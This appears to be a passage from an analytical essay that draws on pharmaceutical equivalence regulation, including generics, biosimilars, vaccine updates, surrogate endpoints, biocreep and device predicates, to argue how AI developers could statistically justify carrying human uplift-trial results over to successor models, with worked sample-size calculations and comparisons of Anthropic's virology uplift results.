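Other regulators made similar changes in 2026. The European Medicines Agency's *Reflection paper on a tailored clinical approach in biosimilar development* (2026) concluded on 16 March that most biosimilars would no longer need an efficacy trial. Health Canada followed with final guidance on 19 May, according to Mondaq's *Health Canada Finalizes Biosimilar Guidance*. The FDA proposed on 9 March to recommend fewer blood-level studies, which cost $40 million on average by its commissioner's estimate, and withdrew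 its 2015 guidance on biosimilars, as Al-Faruque reported in *FDA proposes major change to biosimilar PK study requirements* (2026). On 13 October, it also finalised guidance that applies the principles of Q5E to later manufacturing changes in biosimilars, according to Legal 500's *FDA Finalizes Q&A Guidance On Postapproval Manufacturing Changes* (2026).

A sensitive test is useful only if the differences it finds are the ones that matter. Drug regulators have evidence of this for laboratory tests of biosimilars. For years, companies compared biosimilars with the original drugs both in the laboratory and in patients, and the European Medicines Agency found that the efficacy trials generally added nothing pivotal. An AI developer could make the FDA's argument for benchmarks, which pick up small differences between models that an uplift trial the size of Hong and colleagues' would miss. But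 developers lack evidence that those differences are the ones that matter, because nobody has a comparable record of benchmark comparisons and uplift trials on the same pairs of models.

The European agency also shows how to base limits on measured variation instead of picking a round number. The company measures at least ten batches of the original, often 15 to 30, and sets the allowed range at the average plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The multiple is smaller for more critical properties. A copy within this range differs from the original no more than the original's batches differ from each other.

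A good plan also states in advance what the company will do if a critical property falls outside its range. The European Medicines Agency warns that results from a less sensitive test typically can't outweigh a difference found with a sensitive one. The company can sometimes respond with a test closer to what happens in the body, but it has to justify this carefully. Anthropic's new metric for the RNA task was a response of this kind, but the company hadn't announced it in advance.

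### New populations and updated vaccines

Sometimes the patient population changes rather than the drug. A company may have tested a drug in the United States and want to sell it in Japan, where patients may differ in genetics, body weight or diet, and doctors may treat the disease differently. For such cases, ICH's guideline E5, *Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (1998), defines a bridging study as one done in the new region to provide data on how the drug acts there, or on its efficacy, safety or dosage, so that regulators can apply the foreign trial results to the new population.

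The size of the bridging study depends on what is in doubt. If the drug isn't very sensitive to differences between populations and medical practice is similar, the company may not need one. Otherwise it might measure a short-term response such as blood pressure, or run a controlled trial at several doses. If people in the new region respond similarly, the older trials count there too. If they need a different dose to get the same benefit and safety, the trials can still count with the dose adjusted. E5 sets no numerical limit for "similar", so regulators have more discretion than they do with generics.

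The same question arises when someone applies the results of an uplift trial on students to trained chemists, even if the model hasn't changed. The chemists might benefit more from the model because they ask better questions, or less because they already know most of the information it provides.

Influenza vaccines may get new strains every year because the virus changes, and manufacturers don't have time to run a trial that counts infections before they ship each new version. Regulators rely instead on the established manufacturing process and on what they know about antibodies. The usual blood test measures how far a laboratory can dilute a person's serum before it stops blocking the virus. Older infection studies linked a titre of 1:40, meaning that the serum still works at one part in 40, to roughly half the risk of infection. Until the mid-2010s, European regulators also required manufacturers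 to run a small yearly trial of the new vaccine in at least 50 younger and 50 older adults. One criterion was that more than 70% of the younger group reach that titre.

For COVID-19 vaccines, the FDA's guidance of February 2021 let manufacturers support a version for a new variant by comparing the antibody levels it produced with those from the original vaccine. The new version's average level could be lower by a factor of at most 1.5, after allowing for statistical uncertainty. The agency went further in August 2022, when it authorised boosters against BA.4 and BA.5 before anyone had clinical results for them. It relied on human data for a similar booster against BA.1 and on tests of the new boosters in mice.

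How far regulators trust antibody data also depends on who will get the vaccine. In May 2025, FDA officials Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that antibody data would still be enough for approval in people over 65 or at high risk from COVID-19. For healthy younger people, they expected to require randomised trials that measured illness itself. Antibodies still showed that the vaccine produced a response, but the officials no longer thought this established a worthwhile benefit for people at low risk.

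### What the procedures have in common

| Procedure | What stays the same | Quick measurement | Earlier evidence | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic drug | Active ingredient, strength and form | Exposure and peak in the blood | Trials of the original | 80% to 125% |
| Biological product | Basic structure and mechanism | Laboratory tests, often with blood levels | Trials and use of the original | Often a range based on the original's batches |
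| New population | The drug | Response in a bridging study | Trials in the first region | "Similar", with no set number |
| Updated vaccine | Type of vaccine and manufacturing process | Antibody levels | Infection studies and trials of earlier versions | For example, at most 1.5 times lower |

In each procedure, scientists know roughly how the product affects the measured quantity and how that quantity affects the outcome. Regulators also decide in advance what to measure and, except under E5, usually how large a difference to accept.

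The earlier trials show that the original product works, and they help to show that the quick measurement rises and falls with the outcome. A single uplift trial on one model can do only the first of these. To learn whether benchmark scores rise and fall with what people achieve, researchers need human results on several models with different scores.

### The bupropion tablet that regulators didn't test

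The FDA approved five generic versions of the 300 mg tablet of Wellbutrin XL, a slow-release form of the antidepressant bupropion, without anyone having compared them with the original. The manufacturers had tested only their 150 mg tablets against it, and the FDA extended those results to the higher dose. According to the FDA's *Bupropion Hydrochloride Extended-Release 300 mg Bioequivalence Studies* (2013), this followed its guidance at the time. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the agency also worried that 300 mg could cause seizures in healthy volunteers.

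The FDA approved one of the five, Budeprion XL, in December 2006. Impax made it and Teva sold it. Soon afterwards, patients who had switched from the brand began telling the FDA that the drug worked less well. The agency received 85 reports in the first half of 2007, most of them about a loss of effect, according to Citeline's *Teva's generic Wellbutrin XL equivalence validated*. It reviewed the evidence and announced in April 2008 that the two tablets were equivalent despite small differences.

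The complaints continued. The FDA asked the companies to test the 300 mg tablet directly and to include patients who had complained. The companies started a study but ended it in late 2011 because they couldn't recruit enough of those patients. By then, the agency had decided to pay for its own study, which compared the two 300 mg tablets in 24 healthy volunteers. The results, which came in August 2012, showed that Budeprion XL did not release the drug into the blood at the same rate or to the same extent as Wellbutrin XL.

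On 3 October 2012, almost six years after approval, the FDA announced that the 300 mg generic bupropion tablets weren't equivalent to the brand-name drug, and the companies stopped shipping them. Barbara Davit, who headed the agency's work on bioequivalence for generics, told reporters that the FDA had concluded from the information it had at the time that the 150 mg tablet was "doing what it should" and that the findings could be extended to 300 mg (Medical Xpress, 2012). The agency changed its recommendations for all extended-release bupropion (Woodcock, Khan and Yu, 2012, *Withdrawal of Generic Budeprion for Nonbioequivalence*).

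At first, the FDA thought the problem might be unique to Budeprion. It asked the other four manufacturers to test their 300 mg tablets too. By October 2013, three had passed, but Watson's had failed, and the company agreed to withdraw it. The extrapolation from 150 mg had been right for three products and wrong for two. Five versions of one drug are too few to show how often such extrapolations fail in general, but the second failure shows that the problem wasn't unique to Budeprion.

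Measuring blood levels was enough to reveal the problem once someone tested the right tablet. The mistake was to assume that the 300 mg tablet would behave like the 150 mg one. That assumption is risky for extended-release tablets, because the tablet's design controls how fast the drug comes out, and a design that works at one strength may not work at another. A developer makes the same mistake if it runs its benchmarks on one member of a model family and applies the results to another. Anthropic avoided this with Opus 4.8 by running the automated tests on that model itself.

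The direct study needed only 24 people, far fewer than a trial testing whether the drug relieved depression would have. The FDA could have had its answer years earlier if it had run the study when the complaints began.

### From drugs to language models

A language model's weights are the closest thing it has to an active ingredient. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share their weights, so they resemble two formulations of one drug. But further training changes the weights, so the resulting model no longer meets the basic condition for a generic, which is having the same active ingredient as the original.

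Biological products look like a better comparison, because regulators let new versions differ slightly from the original. However, the European Medicines Agency doesn't allow any difference in a protein's amino acid sequence, and it reasons from the principle that structure determines function. Researchers can compare two models' weights number by number, but they can't reliably tell from the differences what each model would help people do. The agency doesn't let companies skip the efficacy trial if scientists don't understand how a product works, and may not if they understand it only partly. It gives many cell-based medicines as an example. Language models would belong in the same group, so by this standard a developer that changed the weights would normally need some new human data, though perhaps only from a small study.

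The blood level shows how much of a drug has actually reached a person. For a model, the equivalent would be how much correct and usable advice people get from it in real sessions, which is the quantity D in Reynolds's formula. A benchmark score is more like a dissolution test than a blood test. In a dissolution test, a laboratory measures how fast a tablet dissolves in liquid. The FDA lets companies skip blood studies based on such laboratory tests, but only for certain drugs. Anthropic's review of real sessions for its verdict on AI research came closer to a blood test.

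Even a good measure of a model's advice would depend more on the user than a drug's blood level depends on the patient, because people choose what to ask a model, which answers to trust and when to give up. The FDA can use healthy volunteers because differences between formulations show up in them and normally carry over to patients. Nobody has identified a group of users who could serve the same purpose in tests of models. Beginners might fail at lab work with either of two models, while a trained biologist could get much further with one than with the other.

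Models also have no fixed dose, because users can try again many times or pay for a setting in which the model reasons for longer. Two models that perform equally at a low setting may differ at a high one. The FDA's preference for testing a drug's highest strength suggests comparing models with as many attempts and as much reasoning as a determined user could pay for.

The comparison with generic drugs does not hold for the outcomes being measured. A generic manufacturer relies on trials of the original drug that measured whether patients got better. Nobody can ethically run a trial in which people try to make a weapon, so human studies of the reference model measure harmless laboratory tasks or written plans. An AI developer that carries over those results is therefore relying on a substitute for the outcome that matters.

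A manufacturer that changes its process is usually trying to keep the drug's effects the same, so it is reasonable to expect similarity, but an AI developer usually trains a new version to be better. The FDA notes that if a change makes a biological product significantly safer or more effective, the old and new versions may no longer be comparable, although the new one may still be acceptable. To carry over earlier tests of dangerous capabilities, an AI developer has to rule out an improvement in those capabilities.

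A dangerous capability is more like an impurity than an active ingredient when a developer is making an upper-bound claim. A generic can fail by being too weak or too strong, but for some impurities, the European Medicines Agency requires only evidence that the level hasn't risen. The developer likewise has to show only that the capability hasn't increased. However, Q5E also requires manufacturers to look for new impurities and identify them where possible. Similarly, a model whose scores on the old tests haven't risen may still have gained an ability that those tests don't cover.

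The European agency's way of setting limits is hard to apply to AI models. Patients have taken many batches of the original drug, so if a copy falls within the range of those batches, patients have already been exposed to differences of that size. An AI developer has only one reference model. Running the same benchmark many times shows how much the score varies by chance, but not how large a difference between two models would be harmless.

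Updated vaccines are the closest parallel to the problem AI developers face. New versions arrive faster than anyone can run full trials, so regulators have to rely on a quick measurement of antibodies. But those antibodies are usually measured in people who have had the new vaccine, or at least a very similar one. Health agencies can also check afterwards how many vaccinated people fall ill, and so learn whether the antibody results were misleading.

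AI developers would get much less feedback of this kind. The FDA learned about Budeprion because patients noticed it wasn't working and complained. Someone who got more help with a weapon than the developer had predicted would have good reason to keep quiet. The developer might find the attempt in its logs, but not if the person was running a downloaded model on their own computer.

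## Showing that two models are equivalent

An AI developer can compare a successor with its reference model using the statistical method behind the 80% to 125% rule for generic drugs. As with drugs, finding no statistically significant difference doesn't show that two models are equivalent. A significance test starts from the assumption that there is no difference, and a small or careless study rarely produces enough evidence to reject it.

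### Two tests instead of one

Drug companies used to make a version of this mistake. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) describes the standard method at the time. A company tested for a difference between two drugs at the 5% level. If it found none, it estimated whether the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference large enough to matter. This step was meant to catch studies that were too small.

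Schuirmann, a statistician at the FDA, showed that the old method could still favor less precise studies. Suppose two drugs count as equivalent if their true averages differ by less than 20 units. A study of 12 volunteers finds a difference of 10 units, with a standard error (the typical size of the error in such an estimate) of 6. The drugs pass as equivalent under the old method. If the standard error had been 2, they would have failed because the same difference would have been statistically significant, even though the evidence for equivalence would have been much better.

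The two one-sided tests procedure starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is large enough to matter, and requires the data to disprove it. Let d be the observed difference, successor minus reference, let SE be its standard error, and let M be the equivalence margin. The analyst calculates

t₁ = (d + M) / SE and t₂ = (M − d) / SE

and declares equivalence only if both reach a critical value, which is about 1.645 for a large study at the 5% level. The first test rules out a successor that is worse by M or more, and the second rules out one that is better by M or more. In Schuirmann's example, the critical value is 1.81. With a standard error of 6, t₂ is only 1.67, so the drugs fail. With a standard error of 2, t₁ is 15 and t₂ is 5, so they pass.

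As with generic drugs, the analyst can instead check whether the 90% confidence interval, which leaves 5% at each end, lies entirely between the limits. Failing this check doesn't prove that the products differ, since a larger study might show that they are equivalent. Schuirmann also insists that the limits be chosen by experts in the subject, "not by the statistician!"

### The single bound for an upper-bound claim

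A developer making an upper-bound claim needs only the second test. The successor passes if

d + 1.645 × SE < M

Medical researchers use this test in the opposite direction in non-inferiority trials, which show that a new treatment isn't worse than an established one by more than a set margin. *Non-inferiority trials* (D'Agostino, Massaro and Sullivan, 2003) says that researchers should fix the margin before the trial, or at least before they learn which patients received which treatment.

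To claim that the successor is no better at all, a developer sets M to zero. A clearly weaker model can pass this test, but one exactly as capable as the reference would pass only 5% of the time. So if the successor is about as good as the reference, the developer has to allow some increase and justify its size.

Even with a good margin, a study can find a new model equivalent to the old one just because the study is bad at detecting differences. *Through the looking glass*, a discussion of non-inferiority trials, points out that a trial unable to tell an effective drug from an ineffective one will usually fail to show that a new drug is superior, but may well show that it is non-inferior. A human study can miss differences if participants don't use the model they were given. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other arm's treatment,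 the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

Dropouts have a similar effect. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as not finishing. In that analysis, the model arm was 13.5 percentage points ahead in growing cells. Among the 128 who attended regularly, it was 17.2 points ahead (79.7% against 62.5%), a statistically significant difference. D'Agostino and colleagues recommend that a non-inferiority trial succeed in both kinds of analysis, because counting everyone, rather than only those who followed the protocol, tends to make the treatments look alike. A developer comparing two models should also require success in both.

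### What the laboratory trial can exclude

In Hong and colleagues' trial, 4 of 77 people with models and 5 of 76 without them completed the three core tasks. The difference is −1.4 points. Its standard error is

√(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) = 0.038

or 3.8 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −8.8 to +6.1 points. This formula is rough when so few people finish. A method better suited to small counts gives −9.9 to +6.9.

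The trial therefore can't rule out an increase of 6 or 7 percentage points on a control rate of 6.6%, which would roughly double the number of people who finished. The ratio that Hong and colleagues report is even less precise. Its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Even if models had tripled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had about a one in four chance of missing the effect.

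With a margin of 5 points, the result would depend on the formula for the one-sided upper bound. The simple formula gives 4.9 points, which passes, and the better one gives 5.4, which fails. An analyst who chose the formula after seeing the data could get either result, so a developer should fix both the formula and the margin in advance.

### How many people a new trial would need

To compare two models, a developer would give one group the successor and the other the reference model. Suppose 5% finish with either model, and the developer wants to exclude a rise of 5 points, which would double the success rate. For an 80% chance of passing a successor that is truly no better, each group needs

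n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / M² = 6.18 × 0.095 / 0.0025 ≈ 235 people

where p is the success rate. That makes 470 people, about three times as many as Hong and colleagues enrolled. The number depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Success rate with the reference model | Rise to exclude | True rise with the successor | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 points | None | 235 |
| 5% | 5 points | 1 point | 402 |
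| 5% | 2.5 points | None | 940 |
| 20% | 5 points | None | 792 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of people needed. The trial also has to be much larger if the successor is even slightly better, because researchers then have to distinguish a 1-point rise from a 5-point one. Medical researchers face the same problem. D'Agostino and colleagues calculate that an antibiotic trial with a 70% cure rate needs about 400 patients for a margin of 15 points and 900 for a margin of 10. They add that enrolling that many patients can be practically impossible for rare, serious infections.

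A developer could save money by reusing the old trial's results for the reference model and recruiting people only for the successor, but the size of the old group would then limit the chance of passing an equally capable successor. With 77 people in the old group, sampling error in their results would keep that chance from exceeding about 64%, however many new people joined. The old group would need at least 118 people for an 80% chance to be possible. Anyone designing an uplift trial whose results will be reused for later models should therefore recruit more people than the first result requires.

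### How much 300 questions can exclude

Automated evaluations are easier to enlarge, but they are less precise than they look. Suppose two models each answer about half of a test's 300 questions correctly. If the developer treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is √(2 × 0.25 / 300), or 4.1 points. For an 80% chance of passing a successor that is equally capable, the margin must be about 2.49 times that, or 10 points. Excluding a 5-point rise would take more than 1,200 questions.

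The developer can do much better by giving both models the same questions and comparing the answers one by one. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't contribute to the difference. Let b be the share that only the successor gets right and c the share that only the reference gets right. The difference is b − c, and its standard error is

√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

If equally good models disagree in this way on 20% of the 300 questions, the developer can rule out a rise of about 6.4 points. If they disagree on only 10%, it can rule out a rise of about 4.5 points. To do this calculation, the developer only needs to keep the result for each question. Outsiders can't do it from a system card that prints only total scores.

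Running each model several times on every question removes some of the random variation in its answers, but it doesn't make 300 questions represent a subject better. A very easy test can also make the comparison look precise. If both models score 95%, the formula suggests that 300 questions can exclude a rise of about 4 points, even without matching the answers. But no successor could score more than 5 points higher, so almost any successor would pass.

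### When the successor must pass every test

Developers usually run many tests at once. Suppose a successor has to pass 20 independent tests, and a model truly equal to its predecessor passes each of them 95% of the time. It would pass all 20 only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ = 0.358). With the more usual 80% chance of passing each test, it would pass them all about once in a hundred attempts. Real tests overlap in what they measure, so an equal model's chances would be better, but it would still fail at least one test quite often.

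The strict rule protects against wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If the successor exceeds the margin on even one test, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing them all. Schuirmann's procedure uses the same logic, so each of its two tests can use the full 5% level. The protection disappears if the developer can decide afterwards which tests count. A successor exactly on the margin in 20 independent tests has a 64% chance of passing at least one.

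Frequent false alarms are also dangerous because staff get used to explaining failures. Anthropic gave plausible explanations for two higher scores for Opus 4.8, but a developer that explains two or three failures for every release will eventually explain away a real difference. Larger tests would reduce false alarms. For an equal model to pass all 20 independent tests 95% of the time, it has to pass each one 99.7% of the time. With a 10-point margin and unmatched answers, each test would then need about 990 questions instead of 300.

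The developer could reduce the testing needed by choosing one combined score in advance and basing the verdict on it. The developer should build that score from the tests most closely related to the harm, since a broad average could hide a large gain in the one skill that matters. If the successor failed an individual test, the developer could then run it again with new questions, under a rule written beforehand. If the successor failed again, chance would be a much less convincing explanation.

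### Choosing a margin when the harm is rare and severe

All of these calculations need a margin, and researchers can't choose it from statistics alone. D'Agostino and colleagues quote two principles from the ICH guidelines. Researchers should base the margin on both statistical reasoning and clinical judgement, and it must not exceed the smallest benefit the established drug would reliably show over a placebo. In their experience, clinical judgement has never decided the margin. They describe companies proposing 20% and the FDA proposing 10%.

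The placebo principle has a counterpart for dangerous capabilities. A new drug's margin must be smaller than the established drug's advantage over a placebo, and researchers often require the new drug to keep at least half of that advantage. A successor's margin should likewise be smaller than the distance between the reference model and the capability threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer set the threshold at 20% of novices finishing Hong and colleagues' core tasks. In that study, 5.2% of the novices in the model group finished them, but the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 11%, so the developer should count on a distance of only 9 percentage points. A margin of half that distance would be about 4.5 points, and a trial would need about 290 people per group. Anthropic describes its thresholds in words, so nobody can yet do this calculation for a real threshold.

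A margin in percentage points is also misleading when success is rare. If the number of people attempting an attack stays the same, the expected harm is proportional to their chance of success. A rise from 50% to 55% increases it by a tenth, whereas a rise from 5% to 10% doubles it. If one attempt in a thousand would succeed with the reference model, a 5-point margin would allow the expected harm to grow about fiftyfold. It makes more sense to limit the ratio between the two success rates, but that requires far larger studies. To exclude a ratio of k, each group needs roughly

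n = 6.18 × 2(1 − p) / (p × (ln k)²)

For a 50% increase, k is 1.5. Each group would need about 1,430 people if 5% succeed with each model, and about 75,000 if 0.1% do.

The 5% level is another convention that a developer may want to tighten. It gives a successor whose true increase equals the margin a 5% chance of passing. That may be acceptable for a blood-pressure tablet, but a developer might prefer 0.1% for a margin that guards against a pandemic. The trial that needed 235 people per group would then need 588.

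Researchers can't run a trial on success rates of one in a thousand, so they have to measure steps that more people complete, such as growing cells. The margin for each step then has to be tight, because small gains multiply across steps. If a project has five independent steps, each with a 60% chance of success, 7.8% of attempts succeed. If a better model raises each chance to 66%, 12.5% succeed, an increase of 61%. Even a relative margin of 10% per step would allow that increase.

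Measuring a common early outcome can also miss the rare one that matters. Cardiologists hoped that dissolving heart stents would cause fewer of the rare late blood clots seen with conventional stents. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of cardiology trials, reports that several trials found these devices non-inferior on early clotting, and cites them as an example of expected benefits that may prove absent or even harmful. Similarly, showing that novices do no better in their first week with a successor model would be weak evidence of whether a few of them could finish the whole project.

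### How small differences add up over several versions

The arithmetic of the five steps also applies to five successive versions. If each version is 10% better than the last, and the developer treats a 10% difference as unimportant, the fifth successor is 61% better than the reference model (1.1⁵ = 1.61). Even though every comparison was correct, the conclusion that the old human study still applies may be badly wrong.

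More precise tests don't solve this. Suppose a developer compares each of five releases with the one before it on 300 shared questions, with a margin of 10 points. If each release is truly 4 points better than the last, and the two models disagree on 10% of the questions, each release has about a 95% chance of passing, and all five pass about three times in four. The fifth release is then 20 points better than the reference model and would have had practically no chance of passing a direct comparison with it.

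Medical researchers call this drift biocreep. A slightly worse drug passes a non-inferiority trial and becomes the standard for the next trial. If this happens repeatedly, the standard may end up no better than a placebo. D'Agostino and colleagues report that the FDA used to suggest antibiotic margins of up to 20 percentage points, depending on the cure rate, and became stricter because of concern about biocreep. They consider the problem easy to fix, since researchers can always compare a new drug with the best existing one.

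Evidence on how often biocreep happens is mixed. *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated sequences of one placebo trial followed by ten non-inferiority trials, with 500 people per arm. To pass, a new drug had to keep at least half of the standard drug's effect. Ineffective drugs rarely passed, except when a drug's effect changed from one trial to the next, for instance because fewer patients in later trials could benefit from that type of drug.

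This is less reassuring for AI than for medicine. In most of those simulations, the drug with the best estimated effect became the next standard, which moved the standard back towards effective drugs. The simulated new drugs were no better on average than the first one, whereas AI developers try to make each version better than the last. If the newest model becomes the next standard, ordinary progress moves the standard towards more dangerous capability. The exception that Everson-Stewart and Emerson found is also likely to apply, because people are learning to use models and the software around them is changing.

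In *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, Gladstone and Vach (2014) collected 174 non-inferiority trials and used the margins researchers had chosen to simulate how often a treatment that passed would really be worse than the old one. In their middle scenario, 69% of new treatments were worse before testing, and the median chance that a treatment was worse despite passing was 56%. Some margins gave almost no protection. These figures depend on the assumed mix of treatments, and the median ranged from 49% to 62% under other assumptions. Gladstone and Vach suggest that researchers may set wide margins to avoid the time and cost of huge trials, an incentive that a developer with a release date shares.

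### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

The FDA clears many medical devices through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, its predicate. The FDA may have cleared the predicate by comparison with a still older device. Congress intended high-risk devices to go through a stricter process that requires clinical data, but the FDA was slow to move them. At the end of 2012, 19 types of high-risk device, including metal-on-metal hip implants, could still use 510(k).

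*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, by Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg (*New England Journal of Medicine*, January 2013), traces the history of one such implant, DePuy's ASR XL. A 2018 blog post of the same title quotes the article at length. The FDA cleared the implant in July 2008 without a clinical study. Its ancestry went back more than five decades through 95 devices, and many of the predicates had never been tested for safety and effectiveness.

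Two months after the clearance, Australia's joint registry reported that surgeons were having to replace the implant unusually often. DePuy withdrew it in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand". In 2010, the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for hip replacements overall, and DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year. *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (Redberg, UCSF, 2013) argued that high-risk devices should go through randomised trials.

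Small changes over many generations were only part of the problem. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) explains that the implant combined three features which its maker had compared with separate predicates, although there was no precedent for the combination. An AI developer could make the same mistake by showing that a successor reads images no better than one earlier model and plans experiments no better than another. If neither earlier model did both well, the human studies of those models don't show what people could achieve with a model that does.

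A chain of comparisons can even change what a product is for. *Left to Their Own Devices*, a critique of the FDA's device reviews, describes a test that the agency cleared in 2008 for finding where a patient's cancer had started. The agency had judged the test substantially equivalent to software that helped diagnose autoimmune disorders, and had judged that software substantially equivalent to a kit that tested for illegal drugs. All three used computer programs to compare a sample with a database.

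### Comparing every successor with the reference model

A developer can prevent drift between versions by comparing each successor directly with the last model that people tested. The margin then limits the total increase since the human study. *A victim of its own progress*, which discusses biocreep in migraine drugs, similarly recommends tying margins at least partly to the placebo trials of the drug that started the sequence. Anthropic compared Opus 4.8 directly with Mythos Preview, the last model that people had tested. If it had compared a later model only with Opus 4.8, it would have started a chain of comparisons.

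D'Agostino and colleagues advise using the best existing drug as the reference, but the strongest existing model is a suitable reference only if people have tested it and the developer has judged it acceptable. Using a stronger model that the developer cleared by comparison alone would bring the drift back.

Direct comparison requires the developer to keep the reference model running, with the same software and settings it had during the human study, possibly long after customers have stopped using it. No single company could do this for Hong and colleagues' trial, because participants switched between models from three developers. The comparison also carries over any error in the original study.

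Old tests also become less useful over time. As models approach full marks, the scores stop showing how much better a successor is, and if the questions leak into training data, a higher score may reflect memory rather than ability. The developer can write new questions and run both models on them if it still has the reference model. But if the new questions test an ability that the reference model lacked, the old human study didn't measure what people could do with that ability, and the developer would need new human evidence whatever the total score.

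## Whether automated tests predict what people can do with a model

Comparing every successor with the reference model stops small gains from adding up unnoticed, but only if automated test scores track what people can do with a model. Medical researchers face the same problem when they replace a slow outcome, such as survival, with a surrogate endpoint, which is something they can measure in weeks, such as blood pressure. They have learned from some serious failures how much evidence they need before trusting a surrogate.

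### What makes a surrogate valid

In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition of a valid surrogate. A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. He turned this into conditions that researchers can check. The treatment must change both the surrogate and the outcome, and the surrogate must predict the outcome. The most demanding is that among patients with the same surrogate value, the outcome must not depend on which treatment they received.

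For language models, the "treatment" is the switch from the reference model to the successor. The surrogate is the benchmark score B, and the outcome is Z, what the user achieves. Prentice's most demanding condition then becomes

P(Z | B, model) = P(Z | B)

Two models with the same score must help people equally. Reynolds's argument about joining two studies leads to a similar requirement, that two models whose advice is of the same quality must help people equally.

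The standard example of a failed surrogate comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress extra beats, so doctors prescribed them, hoping to prevent deaths. CAST first tested whether a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, and if it did, randomly assigned the patient to the drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Extra beats predicted death and the drugs reduced them, but the drugs also had a lethal effect that counting extra beats didn't reveal.

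A benchmark could fail in a similar way. If a developer wants to apply a reassuring result to a new model version, the danger is that the score stays flat while users achieve more. This could happen if further training taught the model to ask a beginner what went wrong instead of listing every possible cause.

A single trial can't establish Prentice's most demanding condition, that the treatment has no remaining effect on the outcome once the surrogate is accounted for, because a trial may find no such effect only because it was small. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) therefore combine many trials in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*. They estimate the treatment's effects on the surrogate and the outcome in each trial, then check how well the first predicts the second. A surrogate can fail this check even if patients with better surrogate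 values live longer.

For AI models, each "trial" would be a pair of models that researchers had compared both on benchmarks and with people. If s is the difference in score and h the difference in what people achieve, the simplest version is

h = a + b × s + error

With enough pairs, a developer could calculate how much the benchmark score could rise before h, allowing for uncertainty, reached the equivalence margin. That limit would serve as a benchmark margin based on human results rather than on someone's judgment of what counts as a small rise.

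### The paired results for Claude models

Few developers could begin such an analysis. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers and lists a trial for only one of them, Anthropic. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), from the research group Epoch AI, also mentions a trial of Meta's Llama 3.

Anthropic has run its virology protocol trial on several successive models, so the results are the most useful public record for this purpose. Biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons or biodefence, have 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders mark the protocol against a 96-point rubric that lists 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail. The table combines results Anthropic published with Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

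| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using the model | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| People with internet only | 11 | 6 (shared) | 6 (shared) |
| Days in which to use the 16 hours | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| **Mean critical failures, out of 18** | **5.6** | **6.6** | **4.3** |
| Virology questions with images | 0.477 | 0.483 | 0.574 |
| First long virology task | 0.845 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Second long virology task | 0.912 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
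| Creative biology questions | 0.524 | 0.603 | Dropped |

People made the fewest critical failures with Mythos Preview and the most with Opus 4.6, with Opus 4.5 in between. Mythos Preview also did better than Opus 4.6 on the virology questions and both long tasks. Opus 4.5's rank varied across these tests. It came last on the virology questions, first on the first long task, and in the middle on the second, which matches the human trial but only by a margin of 0.002. Anthropic called Opus 4.6 its strongest biology model to date, even though biologists had done worse with it than with Opus 4.5.

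One of the three tests matched the human ranking, which is weak evidence that automated tests predict what people can do with a model. Three models can be ranked in six orders, so a test that ranked them at random would match the human order one time in six. If three independent tests all ranked the models at random, the chance that at least one would match is 1 − (5/6)³, or 42%.

The human ranking is itself uncertain. If the number of critical failures per protocol has a standard deviation of 2, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 would run from about 0.9 fewer failures to 2.9 more, so the two models could easily be in the wrong order. The gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would be more certain, since its interval, from 0.5 to 4.1, excludes zero. Anthropic would need about 70 people per group to show that two models were within one failure of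 each other.

Conditions also differed between the trials. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its hours over an extra day, and Anthropic warns that this may explain some of the difference. An earlier pair of trials suggests that such changes can matter a lot. Participants averaged 0.498 on the rubric with Opus 4 and two days, and 0.668 with Opus 4.5 and four days, an increase of 34%. But the control group also did better with four days. When Anthropic divided each group's score by that of its own control group, the uplift was 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, an increase of only 8%, so most of the apparent improvement also occurred among people who had no model. The failures in the table are raw averages without this correction.

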